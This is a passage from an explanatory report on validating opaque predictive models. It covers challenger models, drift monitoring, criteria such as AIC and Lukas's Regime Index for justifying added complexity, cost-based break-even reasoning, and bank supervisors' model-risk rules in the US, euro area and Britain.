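A stress test shows what the model predicts in one extreme situation, without estimating how likely that situation is. For the portfolio of shares and bonds described earlier, a bank that had assumed a correlation of −0.5 could set it to 1, as if everyone were selling everything, and see its VaR nearly double. The Basel Committee's *Application guidance* required such tests from banks that modelled the risk of their correlation trading portfolios, whose value depends on how many borrowers default together. The main advantage of stress tests over backtests is that they need no record of past crises, but they depend on someone thinking of the right crisis to test.

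### Running a simpler model alongside

A challenger is a second, usually simpler, model that runs on the same cases as the one in use. Epic's old sepsis model served as one in the 2026 study, as logistic regression did in civil war prediction. A challenger can show that a complex model adds nothing, and comparing the two on the same cases takes fewer cases than testing them separately. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and the other 88%. If they were tested on different patients, each would need about 2,000 cases before the gap reached twice its standard error. On the same patients, only the cases where they disagree affect the gap. If they disagree on 100 of 1,000 cases and the better model is right in 60 of those, the gap reaches twice its standard error with just those 1,000 cases.

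A challenger can be useful even before outcomes are known, since staff can look more closely at cases where the two models disagree. It doesn't help when both make the same mistake, as the regression and the neural network probably did about asthmatic patients.

### Watching for drift

A model that passed every test last year can become unreliable as conditions change. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (2021), Wong, Cao and colleagues counted alerts from Epic's first sepsis model around the start of the COVID-19 pandemic:

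| Week, relative to first COVID-19 case | Patients per day | Alerts per day | Alerts as a share of patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |

Alerts rose by 43% although the number of patients fell by 35%, and the University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many. The number of alerts alone showed nothing unusual in the first week, but the share of patients with an alert was already rising because hospitals had begun to empty.

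This kind of monitoring needs only the model's outputs, and at hospitals of this size a few days of them can be enough to show a large change. But the outputs can't show whether the model has become less accurate. Wong and colleagues didn't measure accuracy, and the patients really were sicker on average, since hospitals had cancelled routine operations. Accuracy can also fall without changing the outputs. If a new treatment halved the risk of sepsis without changing any of the model's inputs, the model would issue the same alerts but more of them would be wrong, and the hospital would notice only if it kept recording outcomes.

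### Forecasts for 2040

Long-range forecasts are the hardest to validate because the outcomes arrive too late to be useful. Old records don't help much, since 60 years of data contain only three separate periods for testing a model that forecasts 20 years ahead. Even if the model gets all three right, it could still be wrong up to 63% of the time, because a model that is right 37% of the time has a 5% chance of getting three in a row.

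Forecasters making a prediction for 2040 can also commit to milestones that should be reached by 2028. Missing a milestone is good evidence against the model, but meeting one is weaker evidence in its favour, since models that diverge later may give similar predictions for the early years, as two of the curves in the AI timelines debate did.

A good record on short-range questions is also some evidence, but those questions aren't a fair sample of long-range ones. Paleka and colleagues point out that forecasting platforms attract questions that competitive forecasters enjoy, and that a backtest can include only questions that could be resolved in time.

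Consistency checks can be applied to forecasts over any period without waiting for the outcome. For example, a forecaster who gives an event a 30% chance of happening by 2035 can't consistently give it a 20% chance of happening by 2040. Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 checks on questions that will be settled by 2028. However, they measured the link between consistency and accuracy on questions that were settled within a few months, and they only hypothesise that it holds over longer periods.

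A model may become unusable before anyone can evaluate it. Paleka and colleagues wanted to include the forecasting system that Halawi's team had described earlier in 2024 in their study, but they couldn't run it because developers had already withdrawn software it depended on. If an institution waits until 2040 to score today's model, it will be relying on a different model by the time it learns how good today's was.

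## What tests would show that added complexity is justified?

Validation can show how accurate an opaque model is, but an organisation still has to decide whether it is enough of an improvement over a simple baseline to justify using it. Researchers have proposed several rules for this decision, based on different criteria such as how well users understand a model, how many parameters it has or how it performs after conditions change, so a model can pass one rule and fail another.

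### Asking the users to explain it

Green and Armstrong advise clients who want accuracy to accept forecasts only from simple, evidence-based procedures. They published a Forecasting Simplicity Questionnaire that covers the four parts of their definition of simplicity, from the method itself to how a forecast would help someone decide. Users have to explain each part, because people often believe they understand a method until they try to describe it.

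To check whether a difference in forecasts would change decisions, Green and Armstrong suggest asking managers what they would do in response to several hypothetical forecasts. If a hospital manager would open the same number of beds whether the forecast was 300 patients or 350, a complex model that reduces the error from 50 patients to 20 would have no practical value.

Following the questionnaire would have worked well for aftershocks, where a two-parameter regression that users can explain matched the neural network. But no user could explain how ECMWF's weather network produces a forecast, so a forecasting service that followed the rule would lose the network's extra accuracy.

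A bad model can also pass a test of whether its users can explain it. Many traders could have explained the Gaussian copula and how they used it. Green and Armstrong quote the economist Arnold Zellner's warning that "some simple models are stupid", so they also require evidence that a method works. But that evidence is mostly about methods in general. If an organisation has tested two models on its own problem, those results are better evidence about the models than the average result of 32 papers on other problems.

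A vendor could also raise the score by training the users, without changing the model. That might be worth doing, but it would not make the forecasts more accurate.

### Charging for each parameter

A model's fit to past data is poor evidence that its complexity is justified. The usual measure of fit, R², is the share of variation in the data that the model reproduces. Green and Armstrong describe a 1983 study in which Peach and Webb built 50 economic models from randomly chosen variables. The models' R² values were similar to those of established models in economics journals.

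In the early 1970s the Japanese statistician Hirotugu Akaike proposed a correction, now called the Akaike information criterion (AIC):

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L,

where k is the number of parameters estimated from the data and L is the likelihood, which measures how probable the fitted model makes the data. Lower is better. When errors follow a normal distribution, AIC equals n ln(mean squared error) + 2k, apart from a constant, for n observations. Each extra parameter therefore costs two points, and it has to improve the fit enough to earn them back.

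Suppose a model with ten parameters fits the data 10% better than a model with three:

| | Simple model | Complex model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 3 | 10 |
| Mean squared error on the data used for fitting | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| AIC with 100 observations | 144.6 | 148.1 |
| AIC with 200 observations | 283.3 | 276.2 |

The simple model scores better with 100 observations, and the complex one scores better with 200. The seven extra parameters add a 14-point penalty in both cases, but the same improvement in fit per observation adds up to more over a larger dataset. The two models score equally at about 133 observations.

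Another statistician, Gideon Schwarz, proposed a criterion with a penalty of ln n points per parameter instead of two. With 200 observations, that is 5.3 points each, and the simple model scores better by 16 points. Akaike's criterion is meant to select a model that predicts well, while Schwarz's is meant to find the true model if it is among the candidates. An analyst has to choose between them before seeing the results, because afterward they could pick whichever criterion gives the answer they prefer.

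AIC can fail badly when a model has nearly as many parameters as observations. The curve that passed exactly through the clinic's three weekly counts had no error, so its AIC would be minus infinity and it would rank above any model with an imperfect fit, despite its absurd forecast. AIC also assumes that new cases will come from the same conditions as the old ones, so it includes no penalty for the risk of distribution shift.

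AIC also doesn't penalize opacity. Ten weights add 20 points whether they are published in a formula or kept secret by a vendor. An additive model with 200 parameters gets a much larger penalty, even if its curves are easy to read. An analyst can use AIC to decide whether a few more parameters are likely to improve predictions, but has to judge separately whether anyone needs to understand those parameters.

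### The Regime Index

In *Epistemic Compression*, Steffen Lukas (2026), of the Charité hospital in Berlin, argues that complex models do well where the rules are stable and data are plentiful, but tend to learn temporary patterns where the rules change (distribution shift). His Regime Index is a five-item checklist for telling these situations apart. Each item scores 0 or 1, or 0.5 for a problem that is present but mild.

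| Item | Scores 1 if | Scores 0 if |
|---|---|---|
| Stability over time | AUROC falls by more than 0.05 within two to five years | The mechanisms stay the same for decades |
| Stability between places | Models need retraining at each institution | The data arise in the same standard way everywhere |
| Amount of data | There are fewer than 100 cases per effective dimension | There are more than 1,000 |
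| Quality of outcomes | The recorded outcome is a noisy stand-in, or experts often disagree about it | The outcome is unambiguous |
| Knowledge of causes | The causes are unknown or disputed, or modellers can't build them into the model | Modellers can build in known laws |

A total of 0 to 1 means that complexity is viable. A total of 1.5 to 2.5 is borderline, and an organisation should adopt a complex model only after testing it under shifted conditions. Lukas calls simplicity "mandatory" for totals of 3 to 5. A field that is unstable over time counts as at least borderline, even if it scores 0 on everything else.

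The "effective dimension" in the third item is hard to determine. Lukas first defines it as the number of independent numbers needed to describe a model's behaviour, but then estimates it from the problem, for example by counting the variables in a medical guideline. For deaths in intensive care, his estimate is about 10. With 50,000 stays, that gives 5,000 cases per dimension, which should score 0, but he gives it 0.5. Correcting this lowers the total from 4 to 3.5. The advice stays the same, but the example shows how much discretion the scorer has.

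The index can also rule out a useful model before anyone tests it. Lukas gives sepsis prediction a score of 3, so a hospital that applied the index strictly would not have tested Epic's second, more complex sepsis model. But that model beat the first at all four health systems that compared them.

### The Compression Superiority Test

Lukas's other proposal, the Compression Superiority Test, compares actual models:

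1. Build a transparent baseline from a few variables that experts have chosen.
2. Build the complex model on the same data.
3. Compare the two on data from shifted conditions, such as a later period or another hospital.
4. Adopt the complex model only if it wins by more than a set margin, δ. Otherwise use the baseline.

The test requires developers to justify using the complex model, as the European Central Bank requires of banks that use machine learning. It also avoids the main weakness of AIC, because it compares models on data from changed conditions. Developers still have to look hard for a good baseline, since a large Rashomon set may contain a simple model much better than the first one they tried.

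Lukas never gives a value for δ. He comes closest when he predicts that, by 2029, black-box models in medical trials will often fail to beat established simple scores by 0.05 AUROC, a margin he calls clinically significant. His own study of intensive-care patients shows that the choice of margin can decide the result.

Lukas used records of 68,546 stays from 2008 to 2019 to predict which patients would die. His logistic regression used nine variables, such as age and heart rate, and his neural network used all the available numerical variables. He trained both models on the 2008–14 records and tested them on later patients without retraining. American hospitals switched to a new system of diagnosis codes in 2015, after the training period.

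| Period | Regression AUROC | Neural network AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–14 (training) | 0.733 | 0.954 |
| 2015–16 | 0.716 | 0.740 |
| 2017–19 | 0.739 | 0.760 |

The network did better in every period. Its lead was 0.024 in the period when both models did worst and 0.021 in the last period. A hospital that ran the test would adopt the network if it required a margin of 0.01 or 0.02, but would keep the regression if it required 0.05.

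Lukas nevertheless rates the regression above the network because it degraded less. Between the first period and the last, the network's AUROC fell by 0.194 while the regression's rose by 0.006. But a hospital treating patients in 2017 would have no reason to care how well the network had done on its training data. A model that gave every patient the same risk would be useless, yet it would beat the network on stability because its AUROC would be 0.5 in every period.

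The fall from 0.954 also mixes two possible causes, overfitting and distribution shift. Lukas describes 0.954 as the network's training score, and a network can score much higher on the patients it was trained on than on new ones, even if nothing at the hospital changes. To separate the two causes, he would need the network's score on 2008–14 patients kept out of training. If that score was already 0.76, the later changes at the hospital did not lower the network's performance.

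The comparison has two other weaknesses. The network had more variables than the regression and a more complex structure, so the results can't show which produced its lead. A regression on all the variables would help separate them. The regression's nine variables also included the length of the stay, which nobody knows when a patient arrives, so a hospital couldn't use that regression for decisions at admission.

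### What happens to the 13 out of 15?

Lukas's main evidence for the Regime Index is a comparison of simple and complex models in 15 fields. He reports that the index pointed to the better kind of model in 13 of them, or 87%, and calls the exercise exploratory. These are five of the fields, with each model's AUROC under shifted conditions:

| Field | Simple model | Complex model | Winner according to Lukas |
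|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care deaths | 0.716 | 0.740 | Simple |
| Psychiatric deterioration | 0.71 | 0.73 | Complex |
| Repeat offending | 0.65 | 0.65 | Simple |
| Credit default | 0.674 | 0.671 | Simple |
| Sepsis | 0.74 | 0.63 | Simple |

The complex model had a slightly larger lead in intensive care than in psychiatry, but Lukas counts only the psychiatric result as a win for complexity. If the higher score under shifted conditions decides every case, the intensive-care result contradicts the index and the agreement falls to 12 out of 15. Leaving out the tie on repeat offending makes it 11 out of 14. Judging every field by stability might instead raise the figure to 14, but Lukas doesn't report how much accuracy the psychiatric models lost.

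Five of the 15 fields were also easy cases, because complex AI was already famous for its success in them: protein structure, weather, image recognition, board games and translation. Lukas says he included them as a basic check that the index gives sensible results. Even in these fields, two of the supposedly simple competitors, a physical forecasting model for weather and the chess program Stockfish for board games, are not simple in any ordinary sense.

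The other ten fields all scored 3 or 4, so the index recommended the simple model for each of them. Always choosing the simple model would have matched its record of 8 out of 10, or 7 if intensive care is counted as a miss. Random guessing would get at least 7 out of 10 right about 17% of the time. No field had a borderline score, so the comparison doesn't test the middle category.

In two of the wins for simplicity, the losing model was secret but not clearly complex. COMPAS, the commercial score for repeat offending, may well be a simple formula that its owner won't publish. The losing sepsis model, Epic's first version, was a form of logistic regression, not deep learning as Lukas describes it. These cases support testing secret products against public alternatives, but they don't show that complex models break down when conditions change.

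Credit default is better evidence for Lukas's argument. He trained models on 75,088 loans that the American company LendingClub made in 2011–12 and tested them on 668,651 loans from 2015–16. The score of a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, fell from 0.720 to 0.681. A regression on eight variables improved by 0.020, to at least 0.694 by his figures. The simple model was therefore more stable and predicted the later loans better. However, one of its eight variables was the loan's interest rate, which LendingClub had set using its own assessment of the borrower's risk. The regression could be simple partly because it drew on that assessment.

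Lukas argues that the case for simplicity is probably stronger than published tests suggest, because researchers are more likely to publish a test under shifted conditions when their complex model passes. That may be true, but striking failures such as Epic's also get published.

He also recommends running a simple model alongside any complex one and stopping the system if their results diverge sharply. This could prevent some disasters, but a complex model can only improve on a simple one where they disagree. If every large disagreement stops the system, the organisation has to manage the added complexity but loses much of its benefit.

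### Measuring the effect of each added detail

AIC and Lukas's test both need observed outcomes, which modellers of nuclear waste or a new epidemic often lack. For these cases, Puy and colleagues recommend calculating a model's effective dimensions (its influential parameters and the highest order of interaction that matters) each time someone proposes to add detail.

They applied this to the model of radioactive leakage, which follows the material from the waste through a protective buffer and the surrounding rock to the water that people drink:

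| Stage added | Influential parameters | Highest order of interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Waste | 1 | 1 |
| Buffer | 2 | 2 |
| Surrounding rock | 5 | 4 or more |
| Drinking water and living things | 6 | 4 or more |

Uncertainty increased most when the model was extended from the buffer to the rock. Puy and colleagues conclude that regulators should limit how much radioactivity leaves the buffer each year, which the model can estimate fairly well, instead of the dose people eventually receive. The calculation was useful here because it helped identify a better quantity to estimate as well as a smaller model.

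The right amount of complexity depends on the model's purpose. Puy and colleagues compared three models of COVID-19: a basic one, one with vaccination, and one with several vaccination strategies. The first two had almost the same uncertainty, but the most detailed model's predictions of later infections were much more uncertain. The researchers would use the basic model to study how infections might develop and the middle one to study the effect of vaccines. They see little reason to use the most detailed one for either purpose.

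However, a model's forecast can also become more uncertain because the model accounts for uncertainty that a simpler version ignored. Suppose an epidemic model predicts between 900 and 1,100 infections, and its builders assume that exactly 5% of infected people will need a hospital bed. The forecast is 45 to 55 beds. If they acknowledge that the share could be anywhere from 2% to 8%, the forecast becomes 18 to 88 beds. The second version has an extra uncertain parameter and a much wider range, but a hospital should prefer it because the first understates how many beds might be needed.

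Puy and colleagues found a real example in irrigation estimates. About 50 equations exist for one early step, estimating how much water a standard crop loses to the air, and two of the most popular can differ by a factor of two. Letting the choice of equation vary added only one influential parameter to the final estimate but made the result far more uncertain. A modeller who picked one equation would get a narrower range because it would leave out the disagreement between equations.

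An organisation therefore can't apply the calculation as a mechanical rule. Puy and colleagues don't offer it as one, and they set no limit on effective dimensions. The calculation helps modellers see which details matter and where the uncertainty comes from, but not whether the estimate is correct. In the University of Birmingham's *Number-crunching maths models may give policy makers major headache*, Puy says that few researchers want to run an analysis that might show their precise estimates to be a mirage.

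### Leaving enough computing time to measure risk

A very detailed model may take so long to run that nobody can calculate how uncertain its results are. Helgeson, Srikrishnan and colleagues (2021) use this problem to argue for simpler climate models in *Why Simpler Computer Simulation Models Can Be Epistemically Better for Informing Decisions*. People who manage climate risks need to know how likely bad outcomes are, and modellers can find this out only by running a model many times with different assumptions. Computing time is limited, so modellers have to trade realism against a fuller account of the uncertainty.

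Suppose a team has 50 days of computing time to estimate the probability of a flood that would occur in about one in 100 model runs. If each run takes a day, there is a 61% chance that none of the 50 runs contains the flood. A simpler model that takes seven minutes per run would allow about 10,000 runs. About 100 of them would contain the flood, enough to estimate its probability to within about 0.2 percentage points.

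Klaus Keller, one of the researchers, told Penn State that such a simple model can be more useful to decision-makers than a complex one that makes the relevant outcomes hard to sample. But the extra runs measure only the uncertainty that the simple model includes. If the model leaves out a way an ice sheet could collapse, even 10,000 runs won't show its effect. Modellers can compare the simple model with a few runs of the detailed one, though they may miss a difference that appears only in rare conditions. *The Epistemic and Ethical Import of Computational Simplicity*, an earlier conference abstract, makes the same case but leaves open how best to balance these trade-offs.

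"Simple" in this argument means that a model takes little computing to run, not that it is easy to understand. ECMWF's neural network uses a tiny fraction of the computing that a physical model needs. The need for many runs is therefore a reason to use the opaque network in weather forecasting, although it is a reason to use simpler physical models in climate research.

### What would a hidden failure cost?

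None of these rules puts a price on opacity. A cost comparison can do so, at least roughly. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose a complex model saves a company $100,000 a year through better accuracy, but is harder to check. This adds some chance each year, p, of a failure that nobody notices until it has cost $10 million. The model breaks even when

p × $10,000,000 = $100,000,

which gives p = 1%. If the added chance is below 1% a year, the company gains on average by using the complex model. If it is higher, the company loses.

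Only the *added* chance of failure counts, because simple models fail too. If the complex model has a 1.5% chance of such a failure and the simple one 0.8%, the added 0.7 percentage points cost $70,000 a year on average, so the complex model is still worth using. Monitoring that costs $20,000 a year and catches half of these failures before they do damage would raise the break-even chance to 1.6%.

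The same arithmetic could supply the margin that Lukas leaves blank. Suppose each 0.01 of AUROC is worth $40,000 a year to a hospital. An added failure chance of 0.5% costs $50,000 a year, so the complex model's AUROC should have to be at least 0.0125 higher. If the added failure chance is 1.5%, the required margin rises to 0.0375. The network's lead of 0.024 in intensive care would be enough in the first case but not in the second.

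Nobody can measure p with much confidence. A company using the model has a 90% chance of going ten years without a failure if p is 1%, 82% if it is 2% and 60% if it is 5%, so such a record is weak evidence that p is low. By the rule of three, showing that p is below 1% would take about 300 years without a failure, or 300 companies using similar models independently for a year. The calculation is still worth doing, because it shows which number the company's decision depends on, and anyone who thinks p is obviously far below or far above 1% has to explain why.

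If a $10 million loss would bankrupt a company, it should require a model to do better than break even on average. The company may also not bear the whole loss. If it would pay only $2 million and its customers the rest, it would break even when the chance of the loss is 5%. At any chance between 1% and 5%, it would profit on average from a model that costs society more than it saves.

### When should a regulator insist on simple models?

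*Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) presents a formal model of this conflict of interest, in which a lender builds a credit score and is overseen by a regulator with slightly different goals. The lender wants the most accurate predictions on average, while the regulator might care more about losses in a recession or differences between racial groups. The regulator can't understand the whole credit-scoring model, but it can understand a short summary of how the predictions depend on a few variables.

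The regulator has two options. It can allow only models that use a few variables in a simple formula, which it can fully control. Or it can allow a complex model and restrict only what appears in the summary. When the two sides want different predictions for the same people, Blattner and colleagues prove that the complex model is better for the regulator if and only if

the part of the disagreement that the summary misses < the part of the regulator's ideal prediction that the simple formula misses.

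Both sides are average squared differences. The left-hand side is the harm the lender can do where the regulator doesn't check, and the right-hand side is the accuracy lost through simplicity.

Their example of a disagreement is about home-equity loans, which are secured by the borrower's house. Suppose that having one raises a borrower's chance of repaying a credit card by 4 percentage points on average, but lowers it by 6 in a recession. The lender wants to use the first figure and the regulator the second, so they are 10 points apart. If 30% of borrowers have such a loan, and the summary covers only past defaults, the missed disagreement is 0.3 × 0.7 × 10² = 21. A simple formula based on past defaults would miss the regulator's own 6-point adjustment, an error of 0.3 × 0.7 × 6² = 7.6. Since this is smaller than 21, the regulator should insist on the simple formula.

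Now suppose the complex model also uses hundreds of other details that both sides agree about, and that leaving them out would add another 30 to the loss. The simple formula's total loss is then 37.6, so the regulator should allow the complex model. The regulator could do even better by asking for a summary of how the model treats home-equity loans. This would reduce the missed disagreement to zero, although the summary might describe the model's overall behaviour less well than one based on past defaults.

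Blattner and colleagues tested the idea on about 300,000 people who had opened a credit card in 2012. The lender's model used over 500 variables. With no restrictions, it would have approved non-minority applicants 4.5 percentage points more often than minority applicants:

| Rule for the lender | Gap in approval rates |
|---|---|
| No restriction | 4.5 points |
| Simple model only | 3.5 points |
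| Complex model, with a summary of its main variables | 0.9 points |
| Complex model, with a summary of variables related to race | Close to 0 |

The simple model was also considerably less accurate than the restricted complex ones. Insisting on transparency gave the regulator a worse result on the issue it was concerned about, because a few readable variables can still be closely related to race.

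The break-even calculation and this theorem address different dangers. In the main version of the theorem, both sides know how borrowers will behave and the regulator knows what they disagree about, so the regulator can ask for the right summary. In the pneumonia case, everyone wanted to save patients, and the danger came from a pattern nobody thought to look for. A summary designed to reveal racial differences would probably have missed it.

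Blattner and colleagues expect the best policy to combine checks before a model goes into use with penalties for bad results afterwards. They think penalties alone would help, but results arrive late and often depend on luck, so a regulator can't easily distinguish a lender that chose badly from one that was unlucky. A lender that fears punishment for bad luck may also become too cautious.

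## What do bank supervisors require of complex models?

Banking has the most developed rules on complex models, largely because supervisors let banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold. In the euro area, a bank needs approval from the European Central Bank (ECB) before using a model this way. In a press release, the ECB (2025) reported that the large banks under its direct supervision used their own models for about 60% of their risk-weighted credit exposures and standard formulas for the rest.

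As with Value at Risk, a bank can hold less capital by switching to a model with lower risk estimates, even if it predicts defaults no better than the old one. Depositors and taxpayers may share the loss if the lower estimates are wrong, so supervisors have a reason to check the model themselves. They also have better evidence than most regulators, because enough loans default each year to test many of the forecasts.

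### Effective challenge

In April 2011, after the losses of the financial crisis, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which oversees national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. The guidance's central idea was "effective challenge", in which people who did not build a model and have no stake in it look for its faults and get them corrected.

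On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, which keeps this idea. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the challengers need enough expertise to criticise the model, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the bank to get changes made. They need all three. Several critics of the Reactor Safety Study had expertise and independence but lacked standing, so the study's staff could ignore them.

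The agencies say that a model's inherent risk increases with its complexity and with the number and importance of its assumptions. They want banks to consider this risk along with the model's purpose and how much business depends on it. A short formula that sets the terms of every mortgage needs a thorough review, even though a neural network that predicts branch queues may need little more than monitoring. Banks should also assess their models together, since models that rely on the same data or assumptions can fail at the same time.

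Reviewers usually start with a model's theory and assumptions. For some models, the agencies accept that measures of interpretability or comparisons with other models may be more practical. This is sensible for a model such as a fraud detector, which may have no theory to review. A validator could examine which details of a payment trigger an alert, or compare the detector with a regression run on the same payments. But the agencies don't say what should happen if the regression does just as well, so a bank could make the comparison and still keep the complex model.

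The guidance isn't enforceable. The agencies promise not to criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The status of the old guidance, SR 11-7, was less clear. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, had concluded that SR 11-7 was legally a rule.

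SR 26-2 also has a narrower scope. The agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It defines "model" more narrowly, which the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell lists among the main changes. A model is now a *complex* quantitative method based on statistical, economic or financial theory. This excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic, as well as rule-based software with no such theory behind it. JPMorgan's 2012 Value at Risk model would still count, but its arithmetic error was in a spreadsheet, and a bank that reads the definition narrowly could leave such steps out of its reviews.

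### Generative AI and agents

The agencies left generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions on their own) out of SR 26-2 because the technology is new and changing quickly. Other kinds of AI remain covered. In the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the guidance, the agencies promised to ask the public "in the near future" for information about banks' use of AI.

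That request was still a plan in June, according to CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. By then, examiners had begun asking banks to map their use of AI in areas such as lending and sanctions screening, and to say whether they could shut a system down in an emergency.

The OCC gave a fuller response on 4 November 2026 in *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its own examiners. "Super intelligence" is the US government's new term for artificial intelligence. The OCC advises examiners that they may classify a system's risk by the consequences of failure, the authority the bank has given it and the degree of human oversight, instead of by its technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. Such an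 agent probably wouldn't count as a model under the April guidance.

Explainability is still one of seven factors the OCC's framework uses to rate risk, according to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026). The others include whether the bank can reverse the system's actions and how sensitive the system's data are. Steptoe also reports that the OCC thinks a single validation may not be enough for systems that give different outputs on different runs, or that a vendor keeps updating. But the framework creates no new requirements for banks, and only one of the three agencies issued it.

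### What a euro-area bank must show

The ECB added a section on machine learning to its guide to internal models in July 2025, partly to ensure that these models' "performance justifies their complexity". Its June 2026 revision only removed material on estimating how much of an unused credit line a borrower will draw before defaulting, so the expectations for machine learning still apply.

The current *ECB guide to internal models* (2026) explains how the ECB interprets European law when it decides whether to let a bank use a model to calculate capital. The guide isn't law, and a bank may find other ways to comply. But a bank can't use the model without permission, so the ECB's expectations have more force than the American guidance. The ECB generally treats a switch from a traditional model to one based mostly on machine learning as a material change, which needs new permission.

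For the ECB, machine learning means complex techniques that are hard to explain and that typically have many parameters, fit highly non-linear patterns or need a lot of data. Linear and logistic regressions don't count. A bank that uses machine learning has to show that:

1. The complexity is worthwhile. The bank must avoid needless complexity and weigh any added complexity against better performance and other benefits, such as more efficient decisions.
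2. The model works on new cases. The bank's validators must test it on separate data and later periods, and check how much the results depend on the chosen method, its settings and chance in the training process.
3. The inputs make economic sense. The more inputs the model uses, the more justification the bank must give, and it should consult staff who know the business.
4. The estimates are plausible. If the link between inputs and outputs isn't straightforward, the bank must use explanation tools to show how each input affects the model overall and how the main inputs contributed to each prediction.
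5. Someone else could rebuild it. The bank must document the model in enough detail for this, including the starting values of any random number generators.

The ECB also warns banks that overfitting can distort capital requirements. Suppose a model sorts borrowers into grades and has partly memorised which borrowers in its training data defaulted. In its safest grade, 0.5% of the training borrowers defaulted, but 1% of new borrowers do. A bank that took the grade's default probability from the training data would assume half the true risk. The ECB expects banks to assess this bias whenever they apply a model to borrowers it was trained on.

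Explanations have to be "robust, accurate and actionable", so that a loan officer could use one to decide whether to overrule the model. The bank must document the weaknesses of its explanation tools, and its validators must review the tools at least once a year. The ECB therefore accepts post-hoc explanations, which Rudin would not accept for high-stakes decisions, but it treats them as fallible. The best explanations in Selbæk and Hammer's tests reproduced about 80% of the variation in black-box predictions. The guide sets no minimum accuracy, so it is unclear whether that would be enough.

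If staff overrule a model unusually often, the ECB regards this as a strong sign that something is wrong with its design, especially its complexity. This check is useful and takes little effort, but a low number of overrides doesn't show that the model is sound, because experiments on automation bias suggest that staff may also accept a bad model's output.

### Britain's principles and the case for a trade-off

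The Bank of England's supervisory arm published its principles, SS1/23, in May 2023. They took effect a year later for banks with permission to use internal models to calculate capital requirements. Banks must rank their models by importance and complexity, and for newer techniques, complexity can include how interpretable and explainable a model is. An opaque model can therefore face a tougher review, but SS1/23 has no direct equivalent of the ECB's demand that banks justify complexity by performance. It requires each bank to make a senior manager responsible for managing model risk. It also asks banks to consider similar controls for complex rule-based systems that affect important decisions, many of which the American agencies leave out.

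*Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio, Restoy and Yong, 2025), suggests that supervisors accept less explainability in return for better performance, as long as banks assess and control the risks. It points out that current explanation methods can be inaccurate and unstable, so supervisors who insisted on full explanations might rule out models that would help banks manage risk. For models that determine how much capital banks must hold, the paper suggests that supervisors could allow complex AI only for certain kinds of risk, or apply an output floor.

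An output floor limits how far a bank's own models can reduce its capital requirement. Under the latest Basel rules, once the floor is fully phased in, the bank's risk-weighted total can't fall below 72.5% of what the standard formulas give. If the standard formulas give a capital requirement of €600 million for a bank's loans and its own model gives €320 million, the bank must hold €435 million. The floor limits the damage to the bank's capital if the model is badly wrong in a way nobody can detect. But it also limits the reward for a better model, and it doesn't stop the bank from lending to the wrong people.

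### How large must the gain be, and who decides?

The ECB's requirement resembles the Compression Superiority Test that Lukas proposed. Like that test, the section on machine learning sets no minimum improvement, and it doesn't require banks to choose one before they see their results. A bank can also count more efficient decisions and closer alignment with its business goals as benefits, so it could try to justify a complex model that is hardly more accurate than a regression.

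A fixed margin would not suit every portfolio, because the same improvement in ranking borrowers could be worth far more on a large mortgage portfolio than on a small one. But without a fixed margin, different supervisory teams could reach different decisions about similar models.

European rules penalize some uncertainty by requiring a bank to add a "margin of conservatism" to its estimates to reflect the expected range of error. If the bank estimates a 2% chance of default and the margin is 0.3 percentage points, it must use 2.3%. This discourages banks from using models with unreliable estimates, but only to the extent that they can measure the error. A hidden pattern like the asthma rule wouldn't increase the margin, because nobody would know about it.

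The bank's own validators are the first to judge whether the complexity is justified. The American agencies say that the quality of validation depends on its rigour, not on the validators' place in the organisation. The ECB gives organisational structure more weight. It expects the largest and most complex banks to put developers and validators in separate units that report to different senior managers, and says that heavy use of machine learning may require more separation. Under both approaches, the validators work for an institution that may profit from the model. The ECB then makes its own decision on capital models, whereas SR 26-2 involves no supervisory approval.

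### Models bought from vendors

A bank that buys a model may not get to see its code, data or method. The American agencies still expect the bank to understand the model's design and the data behind it, have someone validate it, and monitor its results. The ECB is more specific, saying that the vendor's contract should give supervisors access to everything they need, including full details of how the model was developed, and that the bank should know enough to take over the work itself in an emergency.

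These expectations are realistic for a credit score from a specialist firm but much harder to meet for a general-purpose language model, whose developer may not disclose its training data and didn't build it for any particular banking task. A bank would probably struggle to satisfy the ECB if it used such a model to calculate capital. The guide covers only models that determine capital, so it wouldn't apply if the bank used the language model to answer customers' questions.

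In the United States, SR 26-2 excludes these models. The OCC's November framework addresses them, and National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* highlights the framework's concerns about whether banks can see what vendors' agents are doing, whether vendors tell them about changes, and who pays for errors. Banks have to settle these points by contract, and a small bank has little power to negotiate with a large AI developer. American Banker reports that vendors' contracts cap their liability at 12 months of fees. Under that cap, a bank that paid $500,000 a year for a model and lost $10 million through the model's mistakes could recover at most 5% of the loss.

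Vendors can also spread the same fault across the banking system. Under SR 26-2, each bank should consider what its own models have in common, but a bank can't easily find out how many of its competitors rely on the same language model. Only a supervisor that collected this information from every bank could tell whether the banks were likely to make the same mistake at once.
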